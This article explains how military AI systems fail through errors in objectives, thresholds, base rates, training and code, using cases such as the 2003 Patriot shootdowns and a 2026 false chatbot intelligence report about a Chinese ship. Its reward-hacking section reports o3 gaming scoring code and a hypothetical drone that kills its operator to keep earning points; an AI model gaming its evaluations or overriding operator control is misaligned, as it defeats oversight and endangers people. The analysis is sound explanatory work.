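# Errors in the formulation, code and training of military AI, and how they are exploited

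## How military AI systems are built and where errors enter

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human judgement, such as recognising objects in images, flying aircraft, proposing targets or searching documents. Some of these systems follow only rules that people wrote, while others learn from examples. Both kinds can fail because of mistakes people made while building them, sometimes years before anyone relied on them in an operation.

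An error is a mistake, made by a person or a software tool, that leaves a flaw in the statement of the problem, the code, the data or the trained model. A flaw may do no harm for a long time. When it makes the system behave wrongly in use, that behaviour is a failure. If an adversary can use the flaw to cause a failure of their choosing, the flaw is also a vulnerability. Usage varies between authors. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) also treats failure as an event, but uses "error" for the standing condition that can lead to it, here called a flaw.

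### Four kinds of system

The oldest military AI consists of hand-written rules. One example is Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar emissions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the early models as predictable, with simple tracking functions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats rule-based AI as "just software", which testers can check with standard software methods.

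Developers train a recogniser by giving it many inputs with the right answers attached (supervised learning), and the program adjusts itself until its answers match. The Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, was trained on more than 800,000 image frames and can lock on to fixed targets without its operator. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate that this many frames would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours if played as film or computer video, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon. The comparison is rough, since well-chosen stills differ from each other far more than consecutive frames of a film do. But the variety of vehicles, backgrounds and seasons in the frames matters more than the number of frames, and a frame count does not measure it.

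An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes a series of choices, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the outcome. It learns to favour choices that lead to higher rewards, without being shown the correct ones. The German firm Helsing has tested such an agent, Centaur, in a Saab Gripen E fighter. Centaur flew air combat against a piloted Gripen while a human on board supervised.

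A language model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on very large amounts of text. The US Department of Defense built its GAMECHANGER application on a language model, and staff use the application to search the department's policies and find ones that conflict.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, writes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026) that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rule-based. She gives no count. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems from public data for 2019 to 2024 and mark 14 of them as deployed, but their list includes machines that are uncrewed and don't depend on AI. The two accounts are compatible because most AI across all weapons can be rule-based while trained models spread through newer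 drones and targeting software.

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI system will not always apply to another. They compare two products for processing intelligence. The worries about Clearview AI's face recognition are false matches and bias related to how people look. Primer's software analyses intercepted Russian radio speech, so appearance plays no part, and the worry is that it may treat a harmless local expression as suspicious. They grant that several approaches share some aspects of training. A weakness measured in an image recogniser may well exist in a language model too, but confirming this requires testing the language model itself.

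The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, focuses on supervised learning. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for them mature.

### Building a vehicle detector, stage by stage

To build a detector that finds military vehicles in aerial images, for example, developers first state the problem mathematically. They cut each photograph into small squares and define *p*, a number between 0 and 1, as the estimated probability that a square contains a military vehicle. The model is the formula that computes *p* from the pixels. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters and are written together as θ. Computer vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and according to the Department of Defense guidebook a parameter generally has no straightforward meaning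 in terms of the problem, so nobody can find a flaw by reading through them.

To compare one setting of the parameters with another, the developers need a loss function, a number that training makes as small as possible and that stands in for what they want. A common choice for a yes-or-no question is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where the sum runs over *n* labelled squares, and *y* is 1 if the square contains a military vehicle and 0 if it does not. For a square with a vehicle in it, the term in the sum comes to about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most. One possible error is visible in the formula already. It charges exactly as much for overlooking a tank as for marking an ambulance as a tank, and few commanders would weigh the two alike. Choices made at this stage also played a part when American Patriot missile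 batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Programmers then write the code, usually one program that trains the model and another that runs it in the field. Suppose the training program reads each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and the field program reads them as blue, green, red. The detector receives pictures with red and blue swapped and finds fewer vehicles. A flaw in code is called a bug, and one like this, which worsens the results without causing a crash or an error message, is called a silent bug.

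People collect the training images and label the vehicles in them. Under the Department of Defense manual, the images may be real, synthetic or both. If a labeller mistakes army trucks under tarpaulins for civilian lorries, the model will learn to make the same mistake, because the loss function treats every label as true. Records can also go out of date, as reporting on the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has suggested.

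Next comes the learning phase, in which a computer sets the parameters. It usually starts from random values, computes the loss on a batch of images, works out for each parameter which direction would lower the loss, and takes a small step that way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and η is the size of the step. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. The process is partly random, so the same images can produce different models on different runs, which testers should allow for, according to the manual. The developers pick η and other settings by comparing candidate models on a separate set of images, the validation dataset. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical error at this stage, in which a team trains a system on many landscapes but validates it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the model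 more closely to European conditions, and it may then perform badly in tropical or East Asian terrain, even though its training images included such terrain. The mechanism, tuning to whatever one measures, is familiar throughout machine learning.

The next step is testing, for which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office distinguishes four levels in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024): the model by itself, the model inside the larger system, the system together with its human users, and the whole on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. Because the ordinary test images may come from the same population as the training images, the Department of Defense manual also provides for an independent test dataset. This dataset shares no items with the others, includes conditions absent from the training data, and stays hidden from the developers.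 It is still easy to put neighbouring frames from one drone flight into both the training and the test images by mistake. No frame appears twice, but the test largely repeats the training, so the score overstates the detector's performance.

Testers also cannot try every possible input. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Engineers of conventional equipment face huge input ranges too, but they usually assume that similar inputs give similar results. That assumption is weaker for learned models because they can be sensitive to small changes in the input. The Department of Defense guidebook lists this sensitivity among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible.

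Deployment puts the trained model on the computer that will perform inference, which means running the model on new inputs. This computer may be a small one aboard a drone, with limited memory. To make the detector fit, engineers may compress it by storing each parameter with fewer digits. If they don't test it again after compression, they may not notice that it now misses the smallest vehicles. According to *AI Failures* (2020), even a system without significant software flaws may fail because its hardware cannot perform robustly in every environment.

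The last stage is updating. The detector's parameters stay fixed between updates, so its accuracy gradually falls as the enemy repaints its trucks and the seasons change. The team therefore retrains the model on images from the field. To save labour, the team might accept the detector's own past detections as labels, but then each past false alarm becomes a wrong label in the new training data.

Scott and Yampolskiy note that it is "often asserted" that fixing an error costs ten times as much at each later stage of development. The exact factor deserves little trust, but errors in the detector do take more work to fix later. Correcting a label takes seconds before training, but afterwards developers also have to train, test and install the model again.

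In the European tuning case, the error is the choice of validation images, the flaw is a set of parameters suited to temperate backgrounds, and the failure occurs when the detector misses a vehicle parked on sand. If an opponent learns of this and deliberately moves its vehicles onto sand, the flaw has become a vulnerability. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, puts unintended safety failures and deliberate attacks under separate headings. That is sensible for policy, but this flaw would belong under both.

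### Learning phase and performance phase

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) uses a simpler division, sorting AI failures by whether they occur in the learning phase or in the performance phase, when the system is at work. In the learning phase, a system may learn "a different, but correlated function" instead of the one its designers want. The paper's example is a vision system that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to tell the backgrounds of the pictures apart. This story is repeated from an earlier work without a date, dataset or error rate, so it is weak evidence, though it illustrates the idea. The paper also cites agents with badly designed rewards, including one that paused a game to avoid losing and one that repeatedly touched a football to get credit for possession.

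They write only that a system may succumb to a number of causes in the performance phase. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, gives more detail and separates causes that arise before deployment from those that arise after it. The causes he lists after deployment include undetected bugs, misunderstood commands, intrusion by hackers, and cosmic rays that flip single bits in the hardware. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used his scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

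Yampolskiy grants that the line between the stages before and after deployment is "not so clear-cut", since undesirable properties can enter at either stage. One difficulty is that an error occurs before the failure it causes. A detector that learned backgrounds went wrong during training, but nobody sees it fail until it is in use. Yampolskiy places undetected bugs and design mistakes after deployment, although they entered earlier. Scott and Yampolskiy allow one case to belong to several stages, and assign the Therac-25 accidents, in which a radiation therapy machine gave patients overdoses, to design, development and operation.

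Some errors enter before or between the two phases. The vehicle detector's developers chose its loss function before learning began, and engineers compressed the detector after learning ended but before it was put to work. Updating turns the two phases into a loop, because the detector's performance in the field provides data for its next round of learning.

Attacks complicate the division further, because an attacker can corrupt the training data in one phase and exploit the resulting errors in the other. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker leave failures due to hacking out of their list. The effect of tampering also depends on the phase in which it occurs. Yampolskiy imagines a hacker who reverses the sign of a deployed system's objective, so that a program meant to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases. This attack works on a system that pursues its objective while in use. The vehicle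 detector does not compute its loss function during inference, so the same change would have no effect until the next update, when training would reward the worst answers.

### How little militaries publish

Outsiders mostly cannot find out how often these errors occur in fielded weapons. Cummings writes that militaries do not openly share the performance problems of AI on the battlefield, and Wood and colleagues admit that describing the more secret systems takes "educated guesswork". Published lists of AI failures mostly cover civilian systems. Only one of the sixteen entries in the timeline that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compiled concerns a military system, the Soviet early-warning computer that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983. Much of the public information about newer systems comes from their makers, including Helsing's statement that Centaur can gather decades of virtual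 combat experience in 24 hours.

Evidence about how flaws arise is much better than evidence about how common they are. Researchers can build a detector, plant a flaw in it and measure the effect, but outsiders can't calculate a weapon's failure rate without knowing how often its owner has used it. Failures can also destroy evidence. Wood and colleagues note that when software is used to predict maintenance needs, a catastrophic failure may destroy the data that would have recorded it. This problem is worse for a munition that explodes on impact.

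Cummings uses self-driving cars as a substitute for military systems, because US regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while the automation is on. In the 2023 reports from California, half of the crashes may have come from false detections, in which a car braked hard for an obstacle that was not there and the vehicle behind ran into it. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users, 10% came from missed detections and 7% from bad planning. Designers had anticipated only the last two categories, 17% of the total.

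For weapons, the share of surprises is the most useful of these figures, because it suggests that foresight and simulation alone miss many problems. The percentages themselves should not be applied to weapons. The false detections are partly inferred from cars being struck from behind, which also happens in about 30% of crashes between human drivers. Other drivers may also be careless, but they are not trying to make the car fail, as an enemy would with a weapon.

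## Wrong objectives, assumptions and decision thresholds

Before anyone writes code for a military AI system, somebody decides what it should achieve, assumes how common its targets are, and sets how much evidence should trigger an action. Correct code does not repair a mistake in any of these. *Machine Failing*, an article on how the US military buys software, cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage. Those figures may not apply to AI, but the article's explanation of why early mistakes last probably does. Contractors tend to work through requirements, design, coding and testing in a fixed order, so operators first comment on the system when changing the concept has become too expensive.

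### What each mistake costs

Suppose an air defence system computes a probability *p* that an aircraft on its radar is hostile, and can either fire or hold fire. Call the cost of firing at a harmless aircraft C_false and the cost of letting a hostile one through C_miss, on the same scale, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − *p* and holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected costs are

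firing: (1 − p) × C_false

holding fire: p × C_miss

Firing is the better choice only if (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), and therefore

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It equals 0.5 only when the two mistakes are equally bad. But 0.5 is a common default in classification software, and a team that never discusses how bad each mistake would be may well keep that default.

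If a commander considers shooting down an airliner 99 times as bad as letting one reconnaissance drone pass, the system should fire only when the probability *p* that the aircraft is a drone exceeds 0.99. A system with a threshold of 0.5 fires at *p* = 0.6. If letting a drone pass counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.4 × 99 = 39.6 from firing and 0.6 from holding fire. The same threshold can also make a system too passive. If the object may be a cruise missile heading for a crowded ship, and failing to fire at a missile is 20 times as bad as a false shot, the threshold should be 1/21, or about 0.05. At *p* = 0.3, the system with a threshold of 0.5 holds fire. If a false shot counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 6 from holding fire and 0.7 from firing.

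The loss function of the vehicle detector described earlier weighted both kinds of mistake equally. This does no harm if *p* is accurate and the decision threshold accounts for the costs of each mistake. Developers can instead build the costs into training by multiplying each term of the loss by the cost of getting that case wrong, and the correct threshold for the model's output is then 0.5. Either method works alone, but if one team weights the loss and another adjusts the threshold, they count the costs twice. For example, with C_false at 80 and C_miss at 20, the correct threshold for a model trained without the weights is 0.8. If engineers apply 0.8 to the output of a model trained with them, the system fires only when the true probability exceeds about 0.94, so it lets through aircraft it should have stopped.

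Many real decisions also allow a delay. If a second look costs *c* and settles the question, it is better than holding fire when *p* is above c / C_miss, and better than firing when *p* is below 1 − c / C_false. With the same costs as before (C_false = 80 and C_miss = 20) and a delay that costs 2, the system should fire when *p* is above 0.975, hold fire when it is below 0.1, and take a second look in between. A specification that allows only two outputs omits the second look, which is an error in the formulation even if the threshold between the two outputs is right.

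A threshold of 0.5 treats shooting down an airliner full of passengers as no worse than missing one target, even if nobody explicitly put a number on the comparison. Choosing that number is distasteful, and commanders and lawyers will disagree about it. The ratio also changes with the mission, so a threshold that suits a ship under attack does not suit the same ship in a peacetime shipping lane. The rule only works if *p* is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the aircraft to which the system assigns 0.9 turn out to be hostile.

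### Rare targets and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

A system's probabilities go wrong when its designers assume the wrong base rate, which is how common the thing to be detected is among everything the system sees. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity (the share of real targets that set off an alert) and *f* for the false alarm rate (the share of harmless objects that do). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alert is right is

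P(hostile | alert) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When *b* is tiny, even a small *f* dominates the denominator.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 gives realistic values for *b*. US and allied forces deployed about 60 units of the Patriot air defence system, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days. Over the same period coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile engaged, which the board rounds to 4,000 to one. The nine missiles were only those that threatened areas under Patriot protection. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documents 23 Iraqi launches.

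A hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would appear very accurate. The table applies these rates to a balanced test and to the airspace over Iraq.

| Setting | Missiles | Friendly flights | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Iraq, nine missiles | 9 | 41,000 | about 9 | 41 | 18% |
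| Iraq, all 23 launches | 23 | 41,000 | about 23 | 41 | 36% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. An operator could learn on the test range that its alerts are almost always right, but in Iraq about four out of five alerts would be for friendly aircraft. By the threshold rule, firing on every alert there would make sense only if letting a missile through were at least 4.6 times as bad as destroying a friendly aircraft.

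With nine missiles, nine in ten alerts would be correct only if the false alarm rate fell to about one in 41,000 flights. To be 95% confident that the detector meets that rate, testers would need roughly 124,000 friendly flights without a false alarm, three times the air traffic of the whole campaign.

The unit of counting also matters. The Defense Science Board points out that with so many batteries and flights, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the 0.1% applied to each observation instead of each flight, a million observations would produce a thousand false alerts. A requirement that gives a false alarm rate without its unit can be wrong by a factor of a hundred even when everyone agrees on the number.

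The actual Patriot performed far better than the invented detector but still killed friendly crews. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American fighter, killing three crew members. One fighter had been classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, according to SpaceNews, a battery locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the Patriot for an enemy system and attacked it.

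Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is one in about 20,000. The base rate explains why such a rare mistake was enough to cause deaths, but not why the mistake happened. The Defense Science Board found several other causes. Mode IV, the electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data links between Patriots and other air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". To handle heavy missile attacks, the operating procedure was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

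These causes compound each other. A working identification system would have lowered the false alarm rate, and better links might have let someone else correct a wrong classification. The largely automatic procedure is the clearest error of formulation, because it rests on an assumption about the war, namely many missiles arriving at once. In Iraq there were few missiles and a sky full of friends. The board recommended more operator control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training. (A better-known Patriot failure, at Dhahran in 1991, came from a clock fault in the code.)

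*Machine Failing* places part of the blame at an even earlier stage. It quotes John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Hawley recalled that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

A friendly-fire error like those of 2003 occurred on 22 December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two Navy Super Hornets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both, Task & Purpose reports. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Houthi forces had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the preceding months. Those attacks made a missile more plausible in general, but the base rate should be specific to the place and time,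 and an object approaching the group just when its own jets are due back is much more likely to be a jet. A later case in Kuwait is less useful as evidence because accounts of it conflict. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* suggests a Patriot was responsible, while anonymous officials quoted by the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter.

### Counting the same evidence twice

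The obvious remedy for false alarms is to require two sensors to agree. If each has a false alarm rate of 1% and they go wrong independently, both will be wrong together only 0.01% of the time, or about 4 times in 41,000 flights. Designers like this calculation because multiplying small numbers makes them very small very quickly. But sensors often go wrong for the same reason. Rain may degrade both, or developers may have trained both recognisers on the same photographs. If the correlation between the two sensors' false alarms is ρ, the chance of a joint false alarm is

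f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

With *f* = 1% and a moderate correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 0.31%. The system would raise 126 false alarms over the same 41,000 flights, about thirty times as many as its designers promised.

The error can be worse when software combines evidence by Bayes' rule. For example, a sensor might detect 99% of missiles and raise a false alarm for 1% of friendly aircraft. One alert then multiplies the odds that the object is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by 99, and two independent alerts multiply them by 99 × 99 = 9,801. With the Iraqi ratio of 9 missiles to 41,000 flights, one alert raises the probability of a missile to about 2%, and two raise it to 68%. But if the second alert is only the first one forwarded over a data link under another track number, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at about 2%. Software that treats the two alerts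 as independent would calculate 68% and, under the rule above with both kinds of error weighted equally, would fire.

The recommendation to improve the connections between air defence systems needs some care. A Patriot battery that receives tracks from ships and aircraft can use them to correct its mistakes, but its own mistaken report can also come back through the network and look like confirmation. The fusion software has to record where each report originated, and designers have to measure how often the sensors fail together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

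Safety calculations often include the human operator as a second "sensor". An operator whose only information is the system's label, and who was trained to trust it, does not provide independent evidence. Multiplying the software's error rate by the operator's would therefore overstate how safe the two are together, possibly by a lot.

Shared weaknesses also increase misses. When either of two sensors can raise the alarm and each misses 10% of targets, only 1% will escape both if the sensors' misses are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between the misses raises this to 3.7%. Smoke that blocks both a camera and a laser rangefinder can cause such a correlation.

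### Rewards that leave something out

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Anything the designers forget to include is worth exactly zero. Training can then favour behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

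The best-known military example comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in August 2020. Software agents flew simulated F-16s in close combat with guns only. The winning agent, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, in which the two aircraft fly straight at each other and the agent fires during the few moments when its aim is good. US Air Force training rules forbid such passes because the aircraft could collide.

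A hypothetical example shows how a reward can lead an agent to risk collisions. Suppose a head-on pass destroys the opponent with probability 0.6 and ends in a collision with probability 0.05, while for a pursuit from behind these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001. The reward is 1 for a kill and −*w* for a collision. The head-on pass then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.05*w* and the pursuit 0.5 − 0.001*w*, so the agent learns to attack head-on whenever *w* is below about 2. A designer who sets *w* = 1, on the view that losing one's own aircraft cancels out destroying the enemy's, therefore trains the agent to risk collisions. If there is a pilot on board, *w* should be much larger, and the agent then learns to pursue from behind.

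So it is debatable whether the head-on attacks were a flaw. Human pilots avoid them for reasons that do not apply to a machine, so they may be a good tactic for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, but for a crewed jet they are a failure of the reward. The simulator also gave the agents exact information about the opponent's position, which no real sensor provides, so the tactic might have been less successful in real flight. DARPA has since flown learned agents in a real fighter with safety pilots aboard, so the trials are now a historical example.

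Newer results show that greater capability does not remove the problem. In June 2025 METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, which asked for a faster program, the model found and submitted the answer that the scoring program had already computed. On a broader set of tasks the rate was under 1%. METR found the behaviour far more common where the model could read the whole scoring code, and the gap between the rates suggests that a reward-hacking rate means little without a description of the test. These were programming tasks, so they are not direct evidence about weapons, but they show that a capable model can find scoring gaps that the test's designers overlooked.

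A widely reported story about reward hacking by a military drone is not evidence of how any drone behaves, because nobody observed the behaviour it describes. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes forbade a strike, so the drone killed the operator, and when training penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The story's logic is sound if the reward gives points for targets and places no value on obeying the operator.

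### Scoring that rewards guessing

Deciding when a language model should answer, like deciding when a weapon should fire, means weighing two possible errors. The model can give a wrong answer, or it can abstain when it would have been right. A confident, plausible but false statement from a language model is commonly called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains separately where hallucinations come from and why they persist.

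Language models make false statements partly because of the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that a model which fits the text well will produce some false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. Its rate of false statements is roughly at least twice the rate at which it would err if used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. The bound is highest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A ship's cargo on a particular voyage is the same kind of fact, and a model trained on a million other cargo manifests can still have no way to work it out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier form of this result, which did not cover questions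 or "I don't know" as an answer.

Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when *p* is 0.01. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

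Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence level *t* in the question and subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5 and 9 points for *t* = 0.9. For *t* = 0.75 it is 3 points, although the paper prints 2, apparently a slip. This is the threshold rule for firing in another form. The penalty plays the part of C_false, the point lost by staying silent is C_miss, and C_false / (C_false + C_miss) works out to *t*. Ordinary grading sets C_false to zero, and so puts the threshold for answering at zero.

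The proof that such grading favours guessing is simple and correct, but it does not show how much of the fabrication in any deployed model is due to grading. A company can reward abstention in its own training whatever the public benchmarks reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about grading but adds that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. Kalai and colleagues also list false statements in the training text and questions unlike those in training as causes. They argue, correctly, that hallucination is not inevitable, since a program could answer from a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. But such a program would be of little use to an intelligence analyst, whose questions are mostly not in any database.

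Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalty on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the application and the users. An armed force can do this more easily than the designer of a general benchmark, because it knows how it will use the answers. It could test a model at *t* = 0.5 for drafting routine memos and at *t* = 0.99, with a penalty of 99 points, for claims that might send troops aboard a foreign ship.

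### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN in September. According to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up the answer as a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the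 operation.

CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, answered CNN's questions. Many other outlets repeated CNN's reporting but did not independently confirm it. Three senators who asked for investigations wrote only of a "potential AI-hallucination", and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failure.

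Several facts that would explain the mistake are missing. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has said which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation. Accounts differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the evidence. Schuler writes that the system reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it both. If the tool searched for material itself,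 it may have retrieved a document about the wrong ship, but if the analyst supplied everything, the mistake more likely lies in the interpretation.

The mechanism that Kalai and colleagues describe fits what is known. The question concerned a fact that follows no pattern, the evidence was apparently thin, and the output was specific and wrong where "the manifest does not show this" would have been right. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* goes further and says that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". It may have, or it may have misread an item with both civilian and nuclear uses, repeated a false claim from a source, or followed a question that suggested the answer. Its first output may also have been hedged, and the hedges lost when the analyst used AI to put the findings into the standard format. Only the analyst's questions and the chatbot's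 outputs could show which happened, and neither is public.

The guessing mechanism can at most explain why the chatbot wrote the false sentence, not why the military began moving aircraft in response. The earlier arithmetic better explains the response. Ships carrying parts for nuclear weapons are extremely rare, so nearly all such identifications from a fallible source will be false, unless there was already good reason to suspect the ship. A false alarm was also exceptionally dangerous, since boarding the ship could have led to fighting with China. Both were reasons to set a very high threshold for acting on the report, but apparently nobody applied one until just before the operation. The report looked like any other intelligence report, so readers may have given it the credibility that such reports usually earn. How people should check AI output is a question for testing and oversight,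 but the chatbot's specification needed to state what actions its answers might lead to.

Widespread use makes this problem more pressing. According to Pentagon figures reported by TechRadar, more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. At a hypothetical rate of one fabricated claim per thousand prompts, ten million prompts would produce 10,000 fabricated claims, though most would be harmless or easy to spot. One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations of this sort had happened elsewhere in the intelligence community.

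### How an adversary uses a fixed rule

An opponent who learns a system's decision threshold can avoid triggering a response by staying just below it. If an air defence system fires when it estimates a 0.8 probability that an aircraft is hostile, and bases that estimate on speed, height and route, a hostile aircraft can fly enough like an airliner to keep the estimate at 0.75. Opponents can also exploit the simplest military AI. The Harpy drone homes in on radar emissions, so a radar crew can switch off its transmitter to remove the signal the drone is following, or use a cheap decoy transmitter to give it another.

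Fixes can create new rules to exploit. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A corridor reduces false alarms only because the defence treats aircraft inside it as probably friendly, so an enemy who discovers where it runs can use it too.

An adversary can also lower the base rate by adding decoys. In the invented example of the detector over Iraq, there were nine missiles and 41 false alarms, so 18% of alerts were right. If the enemy adds 91 decoys, each with a 90% chance of setting off an alert, that share falls to about 7%. The defenders can keep firing and run out of interceptors, or raise the alert threshold and let some real missiles through. If the decoys cost less than the interceptors, the enemy gains even when the defenders keep firing.

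If software assumes that its sensors are independent when they share a source, an opponent can make them falsely agree by deceiving that source. An agent trained on a narrow reward can also be predictable. An opponent who knows that it will always accept a head-on pass can prepare for one, and researchers have trained adversarial policies, which are opponents built to exploit such habits. A chatbot that answers every question gives an opponent a reason to plant misleading documents where the chatbot will find them. Nothing reported about the Chinese ship suggests that anyone did this.

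Defenders can keep thresholds secret, change them occasionally or vary them randomly within limits, so that an opponent cannot be certain of staying below them. Each measure also makes the system harder to test and harder for friendly pilots to predict when they fly towards it.

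## Bugs in training and inference code

Developers can choose the right objective and threshold and still write a program that computes something else. In ordinary software, such a mistake often causes a crash or an obviously wrong result. But a learning program adjusts its parameters to whatever numbers it receives, so a detector with a bug usually still outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, but they are less accurate.

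### What developers report

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) classifies faults in a way that researchers still use. The team read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions about programs built with three popular deep-learning frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for neural networks), and interviewed 20 developers. They found 375 faults of 92 types, counting flaws in data as well as bugs in code.

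The classification has five main categories: the structure of the model, the arrays of numbers that pass through it (tensors), training, the use of graphics processors (GPUs), and calls to the framework's own functions (its API). Training is the largest and includes preparing the data (preprocessing). The commonest types were these:

| Type of fault | Category | Online sources | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
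| Missing preprocessing | Training | 11 | 22 |
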